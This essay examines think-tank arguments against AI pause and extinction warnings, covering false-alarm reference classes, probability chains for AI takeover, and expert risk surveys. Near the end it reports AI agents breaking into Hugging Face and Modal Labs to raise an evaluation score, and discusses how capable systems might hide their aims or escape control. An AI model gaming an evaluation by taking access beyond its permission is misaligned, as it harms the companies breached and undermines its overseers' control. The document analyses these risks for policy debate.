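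The 2021 prediction failed, but Yudkowsky made it when he was enthusiastic about AI. The nonprofit, then called the Singularity Institute, was part of the same plan. He wanted it to pay for building the AI and hoped for "no interference from politicians", which ITIF would have welcomed. He came to fear AI later, and recalls already putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. The grants Grady and Castro mention began in 2016, so they may have helped him spread his view, but they can't explain how he arrived at it.

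Grady and Castro could have made a stronger case from Yudkowsky's other forecasts. Garfinkel (2022) found in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky had expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 Yudkowsky also apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was about twenty when he wrote the first of these forecasts, but Garfinkel thinks it resembles Yudkowsky's present view of AI closely enough to matter.

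Garfinkel's conclusion is narrower than Grady and Castro's. He argues that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time, but he still considers the risk worth extremely serious attention. He admits that he deliberately picked bad predictions, and he later wrote that he would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. Even if his original claim was right, Yudkowsky's record is no reason to discount Bengio or Russell. Grady and Castro don't mention either of them, though both signed the pause letter.

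They also quote Yudkowsky's remark that governments should be willing to destroy "a rogue data center by airstrike". He was writing about how to enforce an international ban on large training runs. The proposal is still alarming, and few signers of the pause letter would have gone that far.

### Musk and the argument from motive

Grady and Castro also wondered whether Musk had signed the letter merely to slow down the competition, since he had created a rival AI laboratory within a month of signing. He had in fact registered the company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, which if anything strengthens their suspicion.

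Musk asked his competitors to stop while he was hiring, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of him. But he had been warning about AI for years before he had an AI company to protect, and he may have been both worried and self-interested. His motives also don't explain why thousands of others signed, since they had no laboratory that could gain from a pause.

Asking whether a speaker gains from a claim is most useful when people can't check the claim themselves. Once the speaker's reasons are public, people can examine those instead. Grady and Castro devote far more of their report to who is raising the alarm than to the signers' main long-term worry, which was that a system much more capable than its makers could escape their control.

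The argument also applies to ITIF, which takes money from several of the largest AI developers. Anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky because of his grants should dismiss Grady and Castro for the same reason, and would then learn nothing about AI from either side. There are also incentives not to raise alarm. On the day the report came out, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A month later the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, although a public that believed them might well want their products regulated.

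### What past false alarms can show

Grady and Castro's main argument is that people have often feared new technologies and the fears usually came to little, so the fear of AI will probably come to little too. They expect alarmists to answer that "this time is different", and reply that alarmists always say so. A good example they give is Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, who claimed that nobody was upset when bicycles appeared, when in fact newspapers accused bicycles of driving people insane.

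But people would also say a technology was different if it really was, so judging the claim requires looking at the technology. A novel can't copy itself, break into a computer or design a better novel, and even the Victorians who blamed novels for suicides did not expect them to kill everyone.

All three of Grady and Castro's historical cases are creative media, and the pair took their headlines about jazz and bicycles from Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares about new technology. Past warnings about industrial chemicals would give a very different picture. Health experts warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, and the United States didn't finish removing it from fuel for ordinary cars until 1996. In 1974 two chemists correctly warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987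 to cut production.

A study in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and found only four that clearly were. But the agency favours precaution, and a count of warnings about food, disease and pollution is no better a guide to AI than a count of warnings about films. Freitas Groff (2023) is more careful in *AI Reference Classes*. He uses many reference classes, or sets of past cases treated as comparable, and separates risks per decade or half-century from risks per event, such as each new invention.

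Suppose, though, that Grady and Castro's cases are a fair sample. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that the next warning is true after *n* false ones and no true ones:

1 / (*n* + 2)

Three false alarms give a chance of one in five, and a hundred give about one in a hundred. It would take almost 80,000 false alarms to reach one in 80,000, the level below which a six-month pause could not be worthwhile in the earlier example. The rule is crude because it treats every possible rate of true warnings as equally likely at the start, and most people would start with a much lower figure for extinction. Their low figure would then come mainly from whatever made them start there, and past panics over things like jazz would add little support for it.

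Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety from extinction than it seems, because anyone alive to check the record will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. Smaller disasters leave survivors who can count them, so if AI were likely to cause several of those before it could kill everyone, their absence would be some reassurance.

Grady and Castro are more careful than their use of the label "alarmists" suggests. They write that "the point is not that all concerns are invalid", and name cybersecurity, deepfakes and intellectual property as real problems with generative AI. They think worries about age ratings for films had merit. They also admit that a risk may have been real even when the feared harm did not occur, because "society and markets often adapted".

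That last admission weakens their inference. If people adapted partly because someone had warned them, the warning helped and was not a false alarm. For each old panic, one would then have to ask how much of the good outcome came from the technology being harmless and how much from royalties, ratings and laws.

The cycle also implies that fear falls as a technology becomes familiar, which people can check. Fear of AI had not fallen by late 2026, after people had used chatbots for four years. The heads of the leading laboratories were asking for a slowdown while two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence. Grady and Castro give no dates for the stages, so a defender of the cycle could answer that the height of hysteria came later than expected. They also don't explain how to tell a panic from a justified fear that keeps growing.

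### From "hit pause" to testing without permission

In its 2023 "tech panic" report, ITIF advised policymakers to "hit pause" on new laws aimed directly at generative AI until the final stage of the panic cycle. The advice did not cover general fraud and copyright laws that also apply to AI. If new rules proved necessary, ITIF wanted them to target "actual harms, not imaginary ones". It praised the United Kingdom for holding back and criticised the European Union for regulating a technology instead of its uses.

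In effect, they asked lawmakers to pause too, potentially for much longer than the six months they objected to. By their dates, the panic over recorded sound lasted into the 1940s, and the one over novels lasted for most of the nineteenth century. The only sign they give lawmakers that the final stage has begun is that people have stopped worrying. With an extinction risk, lawmakers who waited to see which harms were "actual" would wait too long.

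The Center for Data Innovation did not wait to support AI legislation. In *Letter in Support of the Future of AI Innovation Act*, Castro and Omaar backed a Senate bill that would formally establish an AI Safety Institute with a director and full-time staff, create testbeds for AI models, and set up a way to share data on AI incidents with allies. They praised the bill both for promoting innovation and for its commitment to "understanding and mitigating the potential risks" of AI. Their support is compatible with the 2023 advice if that advice is read as a warning against restrictions, since the bill mostly pays for research and testing. It fits less well with the claim that panicked lawmakers should leave AI alone.

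By May 2026, Castro was addressing a more serious danger. Anthropic had said that frontier models, including its Claude Mythos, may surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked of requiring that advanced AI be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro called the cybersecurity concerns "legitimate" and no longer advised waiting for a panic to pass, but he still opposed requiring companies to get approval.

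He gave several new reasons. He argued that unlike a drug, which goes into a person's body, a model is an information product, closer to software or speech, and American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it beforehand. Model development cycles often take months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He feared that a government able to delay releases would use that power for political ends, and mentioned Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War. He also argued that the remedy for insecure software was to fix it, since AI had "changed the economics of exploiting" such software but had not created it.

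The worry about politics seems to be the best of these arguments. An administration quarreling with a company could do it great harm by delaying its application. The comparison with speech is weaker, because a program that can break into a hospital's computers does more than express an idea, and punishment afterwards does little good if the damage is very large. His aircraft example could also support the other side, since airliners are now among the safest ways to travel. Defenders need time to repair insecure software, and a delay before release is one way to give them some.

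Castro preferred voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. He recognised that the harder question is what happens once the government has access to a model, and he worried that officials might use contracts to limit its release. He didn't explain what officials should do if testing showed that a model was too dangerous to release but the company wanted to release it anyway.

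## The answers to the extinction statement

David Moschella answered the extinction statement in an ITIF essay on 15 June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published it. He complained that the signers had left out AI's benefits and offered only the word "extinction" and "two terrifying analogies", meaning pandemics and nuclear war.

### Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

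Moschella first addressed the statement's use of the word "mitigating". People mitigate a danger they can't eliminate, and he found it odd that so many scientists saw extinction from AI as a permanent threat of that kind when many of AI's risks were "still vague and speculative".

He rejected the comparison with pandemics because people want to contain or eradicate a virus, whereas AI is a valuable tool that they want to use. He also thought that governments had handled Covid-19 badly, that the World Health Organization had given in to political pressure, and that America's disease control agency had lost the public's trust. He therefore doubted that anyone should want similarly powerful bodies to oversee AI. On nuclear war, he wrote that AI isn't primarily a military technology and that governments should not try to stop its spread as they have with nuclear weapons. He expected AI-guided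 missiles and drones to become part of mutually assured destruction, which has long reduced the risk of nuclear war because each side holds back for fear of being destroyed in return.

Most of this misses the signers' point. They compared the three risks as priorities and did not say that AI resembles a virus or a bomb. A heart attack and a severe burn are both emergencies, though they need different treatment. Moschella's doubts about powerful health agencies are more useful, but they concern who should deal with the risk, not how large it is.

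He thought climate change was a much better comparison. Like fossil fuels, AI is widely used and very beneficial, with downsides that "typically build up over time". Decades of warnings, scientific panels and summits had gradually changed business and society, and he thought AI would and should follow the same path.

That fits job losses or the gradual loss of privacy well, but it fits extinction only if the danger grows slowly enough for people to notice the early damage and correct course, which many of the signers doubt. Climate change is also an awkward example to use in arguing for patience, since those decades of summits have not yet stopped the warming.

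### Twelve fears, taken separately

Moschella then divided the alarm about AI into twelve fears, which he thought would be less frightening if people addressed them one at a time. His replies to ten of them were, in brief:

- **Lost jobs.** Ageing countries with slow productivity growth should welcome automation.
- **Bias.** Developers can correct it over time with better data.
- **Unexplainable systems.** Organisations will have to answer for their AI as they do for their other machines.
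- **Surveillance.** Countries can choose how much to allow, and legislation should protect privacy.
- **Inequality.** Open-source and cheap systems make control by a few companies unlikely.
- **Deepfakes.** AI can help detect them, and viewers will become more sceptical.
- **Autonomous weapons.** Hotlines and treaties can limit the danger.
- **Hostile powers.** Researchers share so much that no country is likely to keep a decisive lead, unless others drop out.
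- **Lack of human values.** Developers can build values into many systems, though people will always argue about whose.
- **Human worth.** People still enjoy playing chess against each other even though computers play it better.

(The essay has the replies on hostile powers and human values in reverse order.)

The other two fears bear most directly on extinction. Moschella gave each of them two sentences, with no argument for his forecasts. He wrote that general machine intelligence surpassing that of humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever", which would leave "plenty of time to gauge the best path forward". He also wrote that the idea of AI systems turning against people and taking control "remains the stuff of science fiction", and that he saw "little evidence" that humans would lose ultimate control.

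Separating the fears also hides how one can make another worse. People can hold a company accountable for a failed system only if they are still able to act after the failure. Competition with hostile powers gives developers a reason to hurry, which leaves less time to work out whether a system will stay under control.

Moschella tried to find out what the experts were afraid of. He wrote that his first reaction was that they "must be seeing something that I don't", but when he heard signers explain themselves on the air, they often talked about student essays and deepfakes. He had some reason to be disappointed, since the statement doesn't explain how extinction would happen. But books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the pause letter had cited, set out the argument at length, and he didn't discuss any of them. He advised governments to be patient and start by applying existing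 laws, because with anything more ambitious "we would just be guessing".

Moschella's claim that AGI was very distant was a minority view among researchers, or at least a much more confident one than most of them held. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Moschella could still call 2047 a long way off, and the respondents expected the full automation of all occupations to take much longer, so the wording of the question clearly mattered. But a 10% chance within about four years doesn't leave plenty of time.

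AI has since progressed faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only by a little. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. His comparison can't show when AGI will arrive, but it makes "a very long time, if ever" look like a much less safe prediction than it did in 2023.

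### Aliens, black holes and Omaar's proposed institute

Hodan Omaar had replied to the statement even sooner than Moschella, calling it "outlandish" on 2 June 2023 in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* (2023). She admitted that nobody can decisively refute a claim about the future, because something may be possible without being probable, so she applied the signers' reasoning to aliens. Many astronomers think intelligent aliens might exist, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that advanced ones might conquer any planet they could reach. Yet no government gives defence against aliens the same priority as preparing for pandemics, or stops companies from building better spacecraft in case this leads to contact.

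This is a fair answer to anyone who argues only that eminent people are afraid. But several companies are trying to build AI that surpasses humans, while none is trying to build an alien. People can watch AI's abilities improve from year to year, and they have some choice about how and when to develop it.

By December, when Omaar submitted her statement to the Senate forum, she was taking the subject more seriously. She set out three ways in which very advanced AI could cause existential harm:

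- **Accidents.** Developers could unintentionally build a system whose aims don't match human values, and it might launch military weapons or refuse to launch them.
- **Misuse.** A terrorist group or rogue state could use AI to get information on designing a deadly pathogen.
- **Structural disruption.** AI could make the world more dangerous without any accident or malicious user. If it helped a country find an enemy's retaliatory weapons, for example, the enemy could no longer rely on them to deter an attack, and nuclear war might become more likely.

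Omaar's main complaint was about language. She compared the investor Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" to the old accusation that genetic engineers were "playing God". She thought such phrases polarised the debate and made scientists look reckless. That may be true of Hogarth's phrase, but the extinction statement contains nothing like it.

Omaar then compared AI with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which had also set off fears of the end of the world. Two physicists had written that such colliders could be "black hole factories" if space had extra dimensions, and some people worried that a black hole might destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson. Omaar argued that halting the research would have been misguided.

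Physicists had much better grounds for reassurance than AI developers have. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, and some of these collisions release more energy than the collider's. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so long ago. This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and they still exist. This evidence also avoids survivorship bias, because people on Earth could notice if such stars were missing.

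Machines more capable than people have not been tested in nature for billions of years, as particle collisions have, and researchers have no theory of trained neural networks as reliable as the physics of those collisions. The collider shows that a frightening possibility can turn out to be harmless, but the reason it was harmless doesn't apply to AI.

Castro repeated the comparison in 2026 and added "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the world. That example is even weaker because nobody has built such machines, so the fact that they haven't destroyed the world is little evidence of what they would do.

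Omaar concluded that policymakers would have to contend with the potential risks of AGI. Some experts warned of it and others dismissed the warnings, she wrote, and policymakers are "unable to know which group is right about the future". In June she had said that preparing for such risks was as preposterous as preparing for an alien invasion.

Omaar's proposal drew on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. She suggested a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute, which would agree on a definition of AGI, perhaps with several levels, and develop tests for it. If a system passed, the institute would alert the international community and follow a response plan prepared in advance. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could also report to the institute.

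She preferred this to a proposal by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She thought AI safety research was still so young that such a panel might produce only a "brittle consensus", and that its findings could become political. Unlike a large safety research laboratory, the SAGI Institute would concentrate on detection.

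An institute like this could have been useful, if only because people still disagree about what counts as AGI. But AI companies decide when to train and release a model, whereas astronomers have no control over when a signal arrives. A warning that comes only after somebody has built AGI leaves little time to prevent an accident, and a company that joins voluntarily can decline to show its newest system. The evaluators Amodei wants inside each company would have better access. Dangerous abilities may also appear before AGI does, since a system can be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at many other things.

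### Castro's five conditions for extinction

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, which makes it harder to explain his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

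In his essay for the Center for Data Innovation that month, Castro replied that there is "no empirical basis" for any such number. No AI system has become a self-improving agent with its own goal of eliminating people, so nobody can count how often that happens. Nobody has a model that turns today's capabilities into a probability of extinction, either.

Castro is right that nobody measured the 10%, which Hubinger presented as his personal estimate. But people need such estimates to make decisions about things that have never happened, and Castro can't entirely avoid them either. To conclude that slowing AI would do more harm than good, he has to judge that the risk is small or that a slowdown would hardly reduce it.

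Castro gave a reason for thinking it small. In his account, extinction depends on a long chain of conditions:

1. An AI system becomes vastly more capable.
2. It has objectives that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and access to resources.
4. People fail to detect or contain what it does.
5. It overcomes the remaining technical, institutional and physical obstacles.

The chance that all five hold is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions already hold:

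P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × P(4 given 1–3) × P(5 given 1–4)

Castro did not put numbers on the steps. If every step has the same probability, the results are:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 50% | about 3% |
| 63% | about 10% |
| 80% | about 33% |
| 90% | about 59% |

The chain can therefore support almost any conclusion. Someone who assigns each step a probability of 63% arrives at Hubinger's figure. Each step would need a probability of only about 10% to bring the result below one in 80,000, the level at which a six-month pause could not be worthwhile in the earlier example.

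Treating the probabilities as conditional makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes so capable that people can't contain it, and that they could easily contain anything weaker. The first and fourth conditions then each have a 50% chance. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives 25%, but the chance of both is 50%, because the fourth always holds when the first does. A capable system with conflicting aims would also be better at hiding them, so people can't estimate the probability of the fourth condition from how easily they catch today's models.

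The dependence can also support Castro's case. He argues that more capable AI may be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, in which case the chance of conflicting objectives might fall as capability rises.

His chain also covers only one route to extinction. Omaar's example of a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen doesn't require the AI to have objectives of its own. And only one of all the systems that companies build over many years has to meet the five conditions, so the chance for any single system would understate the danger. But a system could meet all five and seize control without killing everyone, so extinction may need a sixth condition.

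Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the works the pause letter cited, does put numbers on a similar chain. Carlsmith estimated the chance of each of six steps by 2070:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically at a high level;
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build them;
- 40% that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy;
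- 65% that some deployed systems then seek power in harmful ways;
- 40% that this grows until humanity has permanently lost control;
- 95% that losing control amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith's numbers are judgements, like Hubinger's, but a critic can see which one to dispute. Carlsmith and Castro agree that many things would have to go wrong but differ over how likely each is, and Castro's essay is little help in judging those likelihoods.

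### What other researchers estimate

Hubinger's figure isn't unusual. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the 2023 survey, the median answer to a similar question was about 5%. Both figures include outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

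Individual estimates vary widely. Alexander reports that Hinton gave 10% to 50%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a non-profit that warns about AI, gives about 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks the chance is at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high".

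Castro could reasonably answer that these estimates are still guesses, however many researchers give them. Being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and estimates that range from almost nothing to 80% can't all be good. But the surveys do show that the worry extends well beyond campaigners and company heads. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

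### AI agents in real computer systems

Castro wrote in the same essay that researchers had demonstrated parts of his chain "in controlled settings". By then, AI agents had already escaped such settings. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This was the incident that Amodei later cited. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training.

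Altman later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare for the new capabilities. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

The break-in bears on Castro's second and third conditions. The agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, which is a small version of the third. As for the second, the agents were only trying to get a better score, which shows that a system can act against people's interests without having harm as its goal. An AI can therefore be dangerous without Castro's condition of "an independent goal of eliminating humans." Omaar had already described such a danger in June 2023, when she wrote that the signers also feared AI might cause extinction by outcompeting people for land and energy.

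The break-in is also evidence against Moschella's remark about science fiction, though not against his claim that humans would remain in ultimate control. People discovered what the agents had done, and OpenAI was able to stop and respond.

Some of the people closest to the technology doubt that this control will last. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball imagines agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the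 very near term".

Castro pointed to the limits of self-driving cars and household robots as signs that AI still struggles in the physical world. This evidence is relevant because his fifth condition includes physical obstacles, and an agent that can break into a company's servers is still far from being able to kill everyone. But an agent with money could hire people to do physical work, so the limits of robots may not hinder it much. The 2026 break-in did not test how far such a system could get, so it provides no basis for estimating the missing probability for the fifth condition.
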